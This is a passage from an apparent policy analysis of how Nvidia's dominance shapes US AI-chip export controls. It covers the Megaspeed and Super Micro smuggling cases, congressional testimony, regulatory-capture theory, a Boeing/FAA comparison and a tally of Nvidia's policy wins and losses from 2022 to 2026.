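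A refusal to sell probably matters more when the vendor is dominant, because the buyer has fewer alternatives. A buyer that Nvidia turns away has AMD and few other places to go. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the joint statement, points out that a supplier can cut off a customer before any government lists it. This gives regulators a useful extra sanction that needs no hearing or published evidence. But it may be unfair to an innocent buyer, which could appeal only to Nvidia.

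### A rule that arrives by letter

BIS can also impose a rule on one company by writing to it. An exporter normally needs a licence because its product is on a published control list, or because it knows the buyer will use the product for a forbidden purpose. But the export regulations also let BIS require a company to get a licence for a particular product, destination or customer if it finds the risk of diversion or misuse too high. BIS does this through an "is informed" letter, which it does not have to publish or open to comment first. The company must stop the shipments the letter covers until it has a licence.

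On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to send certain chips to China, Hong Kong or Russia. The requirement covered the A100 (then Nvidia's flagship), the forthcoming H100 and any later chip of similar performance. Officials cited the risk of military use. The letter became public five days later, when Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of that quarter's sales were at risk. AMD received a similar letter. BIS published a rule for all exporters on 7 October. For the six weeks before that, the two letters took the place of a general rule, which was possible because two companies supplied almost all the chips in question.

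In April 2025 the government used the same method on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the published limits. Epoch AI puts H20 sales that spring at $4.6 billion, about 13% of Nvidia's computing revenue. With a dozen vendors, BIS would have needed only a dozen letters, but it would have been harder to understand a dozen product lines well enough to describe which chips each company should stop selling.

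However, a letter binds only the company that receives it. If BIS had written to Nvidia alone about Megaspeed, a server maker with Nvidia chips in stock could still have sold them to Megaspeed, provided it knew of no violation. To reach every seller, BIS would have had to put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a public list of foreign organisations that nobody may supply with controlled American goods without a licence.

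A letter also removes any doubt about what the recipient knew. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a Nvidia spokesperson as saying that Megaspeed was neither on the Entity List nor the subject of an "is informed" letter when Nvidia blocked it, so the block was voluntary. In December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked the Commerce Department for a list of every such letter since January 2025. If none concerned Megaspeed, BIS did not use a quick way to cut off a company it had been investigating since 2024. It may have had a reason, such as not wanting to alert the people it was investigating.

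### What Nvidia does not see

Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that H100 servers packaged by Nvidia itself accounted for 20% of its data-centre revenue, while other companies assembled or sold the rest. The estimate comes from one article and covers an older generation of chips. Nvidia can still know who the buyer is when another company assembles the servers. Hyperscalers, for example, account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Nvidia knows them well. Smaller buyers further along the chain are harder for it to track.

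Suppose a server maker buys 8,000 GPUs, builds them into 1,000 servers, and sells 200 of the servers to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller sells them to a neocloud in Malaysia, which rents them to a company in Beijing.

| Step | Who has first-hand knowledge | What Nvidia is likely to have |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells 8,000 GPUs to the server maker | Nvidia | Its own invoice and the serial numbers |
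| The server maker sells 200 servers to the reseller | Server maker and reseller | The intended customer's name, if Nvidia asked for it |
| The reseller sells them to the neocloud | Reseller and neocloud | At best, a signed statement of who will use them and where |
| The neocloud installs them | Neocloud | What its staff see on a visit, or what monitoring software reports |
| The company in Beijing rents them | Neocloud and tenant | Usually nothing |

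Nvidia knows less about where its chips are with each resale, and even a location check would not identify who ultimately rents them. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in November 2026 about reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. BIS announced its remote-access rule the day after her letter.

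Having several companies between Nvidia and the final buyer also makes it harder to hold Nvidia responsible. Under the export regulations, a company "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and officials may infer that awareness from a deliberate effort not to find out. But a prosecutor would have to show which facts the vendor avoided, which is hard when two or three other companies have each signed a statement that the sale was proper.

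More vendors would not improve any of this. Ten chip designers would sell through many of the same server makers and resellers, and each would know roughly as little as Nvidia does now. A dominant vendor's one advantage is that it can impose the same contract terms on the whole supply chain, as Nvidia is trying to do by requiring Fleet Intelligence.

### Super Micro

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, and two other people with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China without licences. The case concerns about $2.5 billion of hardware, and the co-founder denies the charges, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. Prosecutors allege that the group sold the servers on paper to a company in Southeast Asia, had them repacked in unmarked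 boxes for China, and set out thousands of dummy machines for inspectors to find. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

If the allegations are true, Nvidia's sales records would have been of little use, because they would have shown ordinary sales to one of its largest server makers. This fits Nvidia's general account of smuggling. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* reports that Huang, speaking to senators in December, blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. Officials' public questions to Nvidia have mostly been about Megaspeed, although Scott ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records on Super Micro too.

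Even the server maker's records might have looked correct, since they would have named a real company in a permitted country. Checking for the real servers required a visit to the warehouse, and the dummy machines were supposedly there to satisfy the visitor.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a bigger but much less settled case. It bought up to $13 billion of servers, CBS News reports. The Commerce Department says it noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring and opened an investigation in 2024. In June 2025, the month Nvidia banned Megaspeed, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead and has announced no charges. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In late November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia's ban, Commerce added Megaspeed to a list of companies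 that need a licence to buy advanced technology, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

Huang explained the ban in his Senate testimony, as reported in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia had been checking its shipments to Megaspeed. The servers often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months before they were set up, and Megaspeed blocked some of the checks. Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in every box, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on the no-sell list.

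Nvidia probably learned more from the refusal than from the boxes it did open. If one box in ten were empty, an inspector who opened 20 at random would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one empty box. If the customer chose the 20 boxes, finding them all full would prove almost nothing. Having a vendor that is willing to check is an advantage because Nvidia could respond to a refusal by ending sales at once, while a government agency would normally want firmer evidence before it listed a company publicly.

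It is disputed whether the ban worked. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025. He also asks whether the ban covered two subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, according to the conservative news site RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). A subsidiary that bought from a reseller might not appear under Megaspeed's name in Nvidia's records. Nvidia says the ban prohibited any further sales or shipments to Megaspeed and remains in force.

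Officials have not proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Jensen Huang said in early December that Nvidia had found no proof of it but was still investigating.

### Three days of testimony

On 1 December 2026 Huang answered questions under oath from leaders of two House committees for nearly 12 hours. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority, the things he did not know or could not recall included how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, what checks Nvidia had made on it and why the sales had stopped. Huang said Teter was responsible for export compliance.

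Lawmakers interviewed Teter the next day, and he told them he was not in charge of compliance either. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded that Nvidia had "no real person in charge" of compliance, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang in interview, US lawmakers say* (2026). Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said Teter knew all the answers about Nvidia's customers and their ties to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, was also in the room and found Teter unable to answer questions about export compliance. In a statement his committee published that evening, *Moolenaar* (2026), he called Nvidia "unable - or unwilling" to uncover basic facts about its customers, and noted that news organisations with far fewer resources had done so.

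These are politicians' accounts of closed sessions, and they don't agree with one another. Meeks first told reporters Huang had accepted that some American AI chips had been diverted, without specifying Nvidia's, and later said Huang had accepted that Nvidia's chips had been diverted. Huang settled the point in public on 3 December, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips inside. He said the smuggling happened several sales away from Nvidia, with "our customers' customers' customer". He also said he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's direct customers did not send chips to China, as CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports. Both statements could be true, given how the chain works.

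Huang's answers about the investigations are harder to reconcile. He said he did not recall anyone in the federal government questioning him about smuggling and that, to his knowledge, no law enforcement body had asked him to preserve or hand over records. But the Commerce Department had requested Nvidia's Megaspeed records in May 2025. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), citing an unnamed source, also reports that the Justice Department had sent Nvidia subpoenas over possible smuggling, some of them months earlier, and that investigators do not regard the company as a target. Huang may have been answering only for himself. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that he also said he learned of the government's investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024" and heard of Nvidia's own ban only "sometime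 later".

The testimony shows that having one company to deal with helps officials less if nobody inside it will say that compliance is their job. Mast compared Nvidia's controls to those of a maker of video game chips, and Huang said that he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly until recently. More than four years after the first letter about the A100, Nvidia announced that it would hire a chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board. In an opening statement quoted in Xinhua's *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to "comply fully" with U.S. policy* (2026), Huang told the senators that Nvidia had also created a post of vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls. The compliance officer will at least give officials someone to contact. The officer may find it awkward to stop a large sale while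 reporting to the chief executive, though reporting to the board as well should help.

### The company with the best records is also the seller

Nvidia knows more than any regulator about who buys its chips, but it earns money from every sale. The usual remedy for this conflict of interest is a fine large enough to make an illegal sale unprofitable. In 2023 Seagate, which makes disk drives, agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion of drives without the necessary licences. BIS said this was more than twice Seagate's estimated net profit on the sales. The fine was about 27% of the sales' value, and at Nvidia's margins, a fine at the same rate would leave it with most of its gross profit. Those margins come partly from the lack of competitors, so the dominance that makes Nvidia convenient to deal with also makes it harder to deter with fines.

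The law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. On a sale worth *V*, a vendor with a 70% margin gains 0.7*V* and risks losing 2*V*. If *p* is the chance that BIS catches the sale and imposes the maximum, the sale pays when

0.7*V* > *p* × 2*V*, that is, when *p* < 0.35.

This leaves out lost licences, damage to reputation and possible prison terms for executives. It also assumes that Nvidia has broken the law, which an indirect sale might not show.

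The sum overstates the temptation to sell to a doubtful buyer, though, because Nvidia can usually sell the same chips to somebody else. While its best chips are scarce, Nvidia loses little revenue by turning away Megaspeed. A struggling vendor with unsold stock would find the same decision much harder. Nvidia stopped the sales in June 2025, when no law required it to.

Nvidia's incentives may do more to distort what it says about smuggling. If it admits that smuggling is common, it strengthens the case for tighter rules that would cost it sales in whole countries. In May 2025, the month of the records request, Huang said in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* recounts that he later said Nvidia had repeatedly sampled data centres around the world and found none. Huang says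 he believed what he said. Dan Traficonte, an expert on US-China technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that a sophisticated customer could have evaded Nvidia even if it did all it could to track its chips. But a regulator that relied on Nvidia's public account in 2025 would have concluded that there was no smuggling to act on.

The government also has conflicting interests when it enforces rules against a dominant vendor. BIS's heaviest sanction is an order that bars a company from exporting. If there were ten vendors of equal size, officials could bar one and its customers could buy from the other nine. An order against Nvidia would stop most of the cross-border trade in AI chips and would also hurt American cloud companies and allied governments. Nvidia's lawyers presumably know that officials would be very reluctant to issue one. President Trump, who backed Huang's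 reinstatement as chief executive in November 2026, has acknowledged that he did so partly because the stock market was falling.

This reluctance has allegedly already affected investigations. In late summer 2025 Teter telephoned Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees chip export controls at the Commerce Department, to ask about the Megaspeed investigation, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (republished in Hindustan Times as *Nvidia's top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers' grilling on compliance*). The *New York Times* reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Teter stepped in, according to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026). Teter told lawmakers that he had not known about the affair when he intervened. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*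 (2026) records Commerce's reply that it acted "strictly by the book". Unnamed insiders also told CBS News that the department had cut back 50 to 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips after meetings with the company. A spokesman for Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, called this "completely false".

The official record is more mixed. The Justice and Commerce departments say they have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, so Nvidia's importance has not stopped them from prosecuting smugglers. The transfer of the Megaspeed case to the Justice Department could also have been routine once officials suspected a crime. But that would not explain why Commerce left Megaspeed off its restricted list until November 2026. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, has publicly blamed Lutnick for the delay. Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking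 Committee on 17 December.

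## How can a dominant vendor gain a veto over the rules?

If Nvidia's lawyer did get the Commerce Department to halt its Megaspeed inquiry, then a chip company changed how the government enforced a rule. According to the capture argument, this will happen often when one company dominates a market. Economists and political scientists have been working out why since the 1960s.

### Why a few companies can beat millions of voters

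The economist Mancur Olson asked in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some groups with a shared interest organise and others never do. Suppose a rule would cost chip companies $1 billion in profit and spare the American public $3 billion of harm. Each person would gain only about $9, which is too little to justify hiring a lobbyist, especially since everyone else would share the benefit without paying. But a company that stands to lose hundreds of millions of dollars will hire lobbyists to oppose the rule.

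Olson also explained why the number of companies matters. Suppose a $50 million campaign would raise the chance of defeating the rule by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.1 × $1 billion = $100 million to the whole industry. A vendor with a market share of *s* expects to gain *s* × $100 million, so it will pay for the campaign alone if

*s* × $100 million > $50 million, that is, when *s* > 50%.

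A vendor with 90% of the market would pay the full cost of opposing a rule itself. Ten equal vendors would each expect to gain only $10 million, so they would have to agree on how to share the cost. Even if two vendors split the market 60 to 40, the larger one would still pay alone, and two companies can divide a cost fairly easily anyway.

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, proposed a theory of regulation in 1971. He argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026), whereas the usual view was that governments regulate industries to protect the public. In his account, companies want the state to keep out competitors and offer votes and money in return. He tested the theory partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, which tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and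 where trucks were less of a threat to railways.

In Stigler's theory, companies want strict rules that hold back their rivals. By that logic, Nvidia would welcome an expensive security control, because it can spread the cost over millions of chips and a start-up cannot. But Nvidia has mostly lobbied to loosen export rules, because they limit its own sales. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, calls this kind of influence "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens a rule instead of using it against rivals.

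Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They count influence as capture only if the industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns rules away from the public interest and towards its own. An accuser therefore has to say what the public interest was and show that policy moved away from it and that the companies intended the change.

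Capture is hard to prove for AI chips because people disagree in good faith about the public interest. Jensen Huang argues that export curbs hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that this argument prevailed at the White House, although some of President Trump's officials wanted a tougher line. Trump may have accepted the argument because he found it convincing. If it is also correct, Nvidia succeeded through ordinary persuasion, so a list of the company's victories could not by itself prove capture.

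### What AI policy experts reported

The main study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, uses a looser definition, which requires only that industry influence lead to a bad policy outcome. In early 2024, they conducted 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They approached nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI models.

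In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel, meaning that companies shape which problems and remedies officials consider. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Ten mentioned the funding of academic research, and nine mentioned "information management", in which companies withhold facts or release only the flattering ones. Media influence and the social or technical status of executives each came up in seven. Only four interviews named donations and gifts as important.

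Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, which was Stigler's original concern. The experts were not a random sample, and the study collected their opinions about influence without measuring its effects. The interviews also dealt mostly with AI developers. A chip vendor may influence policy in other ways, because it controls a physical product that everyone else needs.

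### The vendor has to build it

Only Nvidia can sign firmware that its chips will accept, so a rule that requires a change inside the chip depends on Nvidia's work. Congress can order the work, but officials may find it hard to tell whether Nvidia's engineers are slow because the task is difficult or because the company dislikes it.

This technical veto covers only rules that need the vendor's engineering. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the draft Chip Security Act would require some way to know where advanced chips are, but would accept site inspections or sworn statements as well as signals from the chip. Inspections are slower and easier to fool, but they need no new firmware. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the act, plans a tougher bill for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to check its licence before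 connecting, a feature only the vendor could build.

Every vendor controls the firmware on its own chips, including a start-up with 1% of the market. But officials could bar the start-up from selling far more easily than they could bar Nvidia, so dominance turns that control into a veto. A second large vendor would make the threat of a sales ban believable again if customers could switch to it and it had built the safeguard officials wanted. If both vendors refused to build it, the government would be no better off.

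A vendor can also act before the government does. Nvidia designed the Fleet Intelligence requirement and picked the customers it applies to. Congress could still demand more, but the debate now starts from Nvidia's version. Some of Wei's interviewees made the same complaint about AI developers' voluntary safety policies, which one said "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation". Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial. A weak location check already in use may well be better than a strong one still in committee.

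### The vendor knows most

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a lawmaker who wants the bill to pass, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the opposite. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, quotes their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, so he is the only source for the story.

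If the account is accurate, Nvidia benefited from a doubt that its own engineers did not share. Such doubt gives a vendor an informational veto, because lawmakers who cannot judge whether something is possible will hesitate to require it, and the company that could tell them has no reason to. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared it to arguing with the military over its own statistics.

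In this case outsiders could check whether location tracking was feasible. Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, said that the technology was available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters in 2025 agreed. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers had demonstrated the timing method on H100s. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that Nvidia itself had called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Anyone with an H100 and some skill can test the idea, so outsiders don't have to rely on Nvidia to learn whether it works. But only Nvidia can say with confidence how long it would take to add the feature to a finished product, or what else it might break.

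Nvidia has a greater advantage in knowing where its chips went, although journalists have narrowed it. In November 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" to China. By then, according to Transformer, the *New York Times* had described traders openly selling H100s in a Shenzhen market, and the *Financial Times* had found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. In October 2026 Nvidia was still calling known diversion insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity, Infobae reported. When Senator Elizabeth Warren confronted Huang in December with the Bloomberg interview, he said his statements had been truthful, according to Engadget.

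Any company knows its product better than its regulator does, so a vendor doesn't have to be dominant to have this power. A regulator can weaken it by judging each company by what the others manage, which economists call yardstick competition. If Nvidia declared a location check impossible while a competitor was shipping one, its claim would not be credible. But the competitor has to be willing to speak up. AMD belongs to the same trade association as Nvidia, and one cautious letter from an association can hide disagreements among its members. Two of Wei's interviewees, both from European think tanks, suggested that larger companies may have more control over what such groups decide.

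### Too much depends on the vendor

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 and returned as chief executive eleven days later, although directors had said in the interim that they did not intend to reinstate him. WFTV's *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*, an Associated Press report, says Trump feared that Huang's departure was dragging down the stock market and that the United States could lose its lead over China as a result. Lutnick, whose department runs the export controls, was among the advisers who helped persuade the board.

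On the day Huang returned, Nvidia's shares rose 34% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 4.7%. To cause that rise alone, Nvidia would have had to make up about 14% of the index (4.7 ÷ 34). It made up about 8% in late 2025, so other companies' shares probably rose a good deal too. Gioino (2026) reports in *'Totally involved'* that Trump said the earlier fall had mattered less to him than the long term.

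Bringing back a chief executive shows how quickly a president may act when a company's troubles spread to the rest of the market, although it did not change any chip rules. A harsh export rule could cause similar troubles. Trump also held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025, though the White House says outside managers make the trades without any direction from him. The government had a financial interest too, because under an earlier deal it was to receive 15% of the revenue from certain chip sales to China.

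This economic veto has two sources, and a second vendor would affect only one of them. The first is the stock market's dependence on Nvidia, which comes from the company's size. The big technology companies have spent about $800 billion on data centres this year, and investors would react badly to anything that threatened that spending, even if two vendors shared it. The second is the AI industry's dependence on Nvidia for chips, which comes from its dominance. A second vendor with chips to spare would reduce that dependence and make it much easier to punish one company. It would do little for a rule covering all vendors, because the rule would hurt both and leave their customers with nowhere else to go.

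Governments outside the United States may face a similar problem. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, asks whether countries that want national AI infrastructure will drop their antitrust inquiries into Nvidia, the company they need to build it. Inquiries can also stall for many other reasons.

### Access and lobbying

On 3 December 2025 Huang met Trump and then met Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee behind closed doors. The committee's Democrats did not attend and called for him to testify in public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). That week lawmakers left a chip export measure that Nvidia had fought out of the annual defence bill, even though Nvidia's big customers Microsoft and Amazon supported the measure, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores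 lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. A small number of people made the decision, and Huang was able to meet several of them.

The Korea Times reports that Huang told senators a year later that he had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at the president's Florida estate. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, said this "cozy" relationship had compromised national security. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports that Huang testified he did not believe Trump had expected anything in return for getting him reinstated.

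Donations on this scale require wealth, and a company can be wealthy without dominating its market. The list of ballroom donors that the White House published in October 2025 also included Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Dominance adds Olson's effect, since Nvidia keeps most of the gains from its lobbying. It also lets Huang present his company's sales as the country's position in AI. It helps Nvidia, too, that officials such as David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, already wanted to sell more American chips abroad, since lobbying probably works best on people who partly agree.

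More competition among chip companies would not necessarily weaken this political veto. In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD were both pressing the administration to get China-related chip restrictions out of the next defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, which relays a report by Politico. AMD competes with Nvidia for customers, but export limits cost them both money. A second vendor could offset Nvidia's influence in Washington only if its business gained from the rules, or at least lost nothing.

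### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Boeing has been the only American maker of large airliners since it took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify each type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. For decades it has let manufacturers' employees do part of this work on its behalf, and under a programme it created in 2005, a company can run an internal unit, whose staff it pays, to approve designs for the FAA. The FAA relied on Boeing this way because Boeing employed the engineers who understood the aircraft, and the agency could not afford to hire an equivalent staff. By the time of the 737 MAX, roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit.

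The MAX was a new version of an old aircraft, with larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the wing to the airflow. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and important parts of the FAA did not know. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

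In October 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees doing the FAA's work. The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee went further in September 2020, concluding that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees acting for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was more sympathetic and recommended keeping the delegation system but improving it.

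Part of the Boeing case meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only pilot charged. The FAA's delegation of powers to Boeing is harder to call capture, because Congress had repeatedly encouraged delegation, partly to save money, and the FAA gives similar powers to much smaller manufacturers. The FAA depended on Boeing mainly because it knew less than Boeing did, and it would still have known less if there had been three American airliner makers.

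Competition may even have made matters worse. Boeing rushed to launch the 737 MAX in 2011 because Airbus was taking orders for a more efficient rival. It pitched the MAX to airlines as a plane that pilots of older 737s could fly without simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software. A second big chip vendor could put Nvidia under the same pressure to cut corners on a security control that customers have not asked for.

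A second regulator proved more useful. China and the European Union grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did, and Europe's regulator carried out its own review before letting the aircraft fly there again. The FAA could still say no to Boeing, the country's only large airliner maker, and kept it from delivering its best-selling aircraft for 20 months. BIS is in a weaker position than the FAA was, because no law requires a chip's location check to have BIS approval before the chip goes on sale.

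### The dominant firm as a target

Defenders of the chokepoint argument can reply that a dominant company is easy to see and blame. Few voters could have named the chief executive of a company with a tenth of the market, and ten such companies could have blamed one another. Senators from both parties attacked Huang in December 2026. The Hindustan Times article *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that the affair also revived three chip measures, which had stalled partly because of the White House's alliance with Nvidia and other technology companies. Foster said that the scandal had won his bill more support. After years of lobbying for light controls, Nvidia now says it supports writing the rule on remote access to chips into law and trusts Congress to decide which chips may go to countries of concern.

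Nvidia was just as prominent in 2025, though, when newspapers reported smuggling worth billions of dollars and Congress passed no tracking law. Attention surged after a story about an extramarital affair and a suspected spy. Public anger of that kind comes and goes, while a company's lobbyists work year-round, which is roughly the imbalance Olson described.

The other reply is that governments have regulated concentrated industries strictly. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have made the largest banks hold extra capital because of their size. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century, needed state commissions to approve its prices, and an antitrust case led to its breakup in 1984.

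AT&T's record supports both sides, however. The company barred customers from attaching devices it had not supplied, arguing that they might harm the network. In 1955 the Federal Communications Commission accepted this reasoning for the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece so that nobody nearby could overhear. A federal appeals court overturned the decision the next year. The judges could see for themselves that a cup was harmless, but a court deciding whether a location check was feasible would need expert witnesses. It could find some outside Nvidia, such as the people who tested the method on H100s.

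## How often did Nvidia get its way between 2022 and 2026?

If Nvidia has a veto, most of the rules it opposed should have failed, or taken effect without changing much. The table lists the main fights over AI chips since 2022 to test this. Its last column matters because a government may do what a company wants for its own reasons.

| Rule | What Nvidia wanted | What happened | What else explains the outcome |
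|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls of October 2022 | To keep selling the A100 and H100 in China | BIS required licences that it would rarely grant. Nvidia switched to the A800 and H800, which the rule allowed. | The Biden administration put military concerns ahead of sales. |
| Export controls of October 2023 | No further tightening | BIS restricted the A800 and H800 too. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits. | Officials had seen chipmakers design around the first rule. |
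| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Withdrawal | The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. | The president had changed, and cloud companies and foreign governments also objected. |
| H20 ban, April 2025 | No ban, then an end to it | The government blocked sales for three months, then promised licences. | Washington was negotiating with Beijing over rare-earth magnets. |
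| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Defeat of the bill | The Senate passed it as part of its defence bill for fiscal 2026. Negotiators dropped it from the final law. | White House officials opposed it too. |
| H200 sales to China, December 2025 | Permission to sell | President Trump agreed, in return for a 25% payment to the government. | The government wanted the money, and some officials thought sales would keep China dependent on American chips. |
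| AI Overwatch Act | No limits on Chinese use of its chips in overseas data centres, according to press reports | The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 includes it, and Congress has not settled the final text. | Concern about China is strong in both parties. |
| Chip Security Act | Its trade association opposed the tracking requirements | The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 includes it, after its sponsors had softened the text. | Sponsors may have softened it to win votes. |

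### Four wins and three losses

Washington has settled seven of these matters, counting the H20 ban and its reversal separately. Nvidia got what it wanted in four, all under President Trump: the end of the Diffusion Rule, the H20 reversal, the removal of the GAIN AI Act and the H200 approval. It lost every time under President Biden. Its share of the AI chip market was probably at least as large then as it is now, so a dominant share was evidently not enough to stop a rule.

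Nvidia's growth might explain the difference better. The company was worth about $300 billion when BIS published the October 2022 rule and more than $4 trillion when Trump approved the H200. A president might ignore a fall in the shares of a $300 billion company but worry about the same fall at a $4 trillion one. But Nvidia was already worth more than $3 trillion in January 2025, when Biden's officials issued the Diffusion Rule, which left about 18 close allies free to buy AI chips and capped sales to most other countries. Nvidia publicly criticized the rule the same day, without effect. The rule is weaker evidence against this explanation than it looks, because Biden had a week left in office and little reason to worry about the stock market.

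The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule was also partly reversed. In November 2026, eighteen months after the Trump administration dropped the rule's caps on Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, Commerce restricted shipments to all three.

### What the decisions were worth

Nvidia's revenue from all products in China, including Hong Kong, rose from $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023 to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, even though it lost every argument over export controls in those years. It won most of the arguments after that, but by August 2026 its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to a company statement cited in a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

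Nvidia's engineers explain much of the rise. The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 and sold the result as the A800. The H800 was a similar version of the H100, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of them. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and relied on computing power alone. It multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation, and one of its main limits was 2,400. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scored

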